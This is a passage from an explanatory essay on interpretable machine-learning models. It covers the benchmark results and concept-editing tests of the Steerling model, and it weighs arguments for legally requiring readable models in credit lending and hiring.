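The base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. The version trained to follow instructions did worse by comparison, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks, while three of its five competitors scored above 50%. All of these competitors are far behind the best current models.

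The extra computation may explain part of the gap. For a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept layer. They found a small gap that stayed constant with scale. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had earlier called this a "fixed tax".

Outside tests are scarce. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing Steerling's concepts would correct its mistakes about patients who might need urgent care. Before any edits, the model caught 47 hazards and missed 85 in cases written by a physician. The best edit of hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the correct answers wrong. Editing random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, so picking the relevant concepts made no detectable difference.

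This tested control more than explanation. When Morishige tried the model that month, Guide Labs had released only the base version, which was not trained to follow instructions. Basu and colleagues also graded the answers with a crude keyword search. Still, if the named concepts had driven these answers, editing the relevant ones should have worked better than editing random ones. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used Steerling's concepts to study what changed when certain prompts made the model overconfident, but did not test whether the attributions were accurate.

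### Should the law require readable designs?

Rudin argues for legal intervention because companies may have little incentive to offer simple models. Those that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if a simple formula did equally well, and Rudin sees no solution except policy. In credit, readable models lose only a little accuracy on large datasets, so a requirement to use them is easier to defend. Regulation B already requires lenders to give accurate reasons for adverse decisions, and a lender can check those reasons far more easily when it can read the model.

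The strongest argument against a requirement is that it could lead lenders to refuse people who would have repaid. A letter can explain a late payment or a short credit history in a way that no fixed field covers, and a lender that scores only fixed fields would miss that explanation. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers on using language models to assess credit risk from texts such as analyst reports and corporate disclosures. This suggests that researchers expect such text to be useful, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary borrower's letter adds. Using text also doesn't always require an opaque final model. Rudin's power-grid data included free-text repair tickets, and the most accurate models were still short ones with meaningful features.

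A requirement would also have to define "readable", and Rudin accepts that no single definition suits every field. If the law required only an "interpretable" model, a vendor might offer one like Steerling even though most of its contributions came from unnamed concepts. Basu and colleagues want regulators to demand evidence that such tools help people find and correct errors, rather than assume a transparent design is enough.

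For credit, a reasonable rule would require the final score to come from a readable model unless the lender could show, on its own data, that this made predictions materially worse. Lenders could still use language models to extract facts if they measured the errors. Lenders see which borrowers repay, so they can estimate much of the accuracy they would lose by using a readable model, but not for the applicants they refuse.

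Hiring is harder because many employers make too few hires to compare models, and they rarely agree on how to measure good work. An employer might never learn what it lost by ignoring the rest of a CV. The law could instead require employers to show candidates the facts that software extracted about them. The candidate for the nurse manager job would then have seen "licence suspended in 2021" on her list, and could have told the employer that the suspension was another nurse's.
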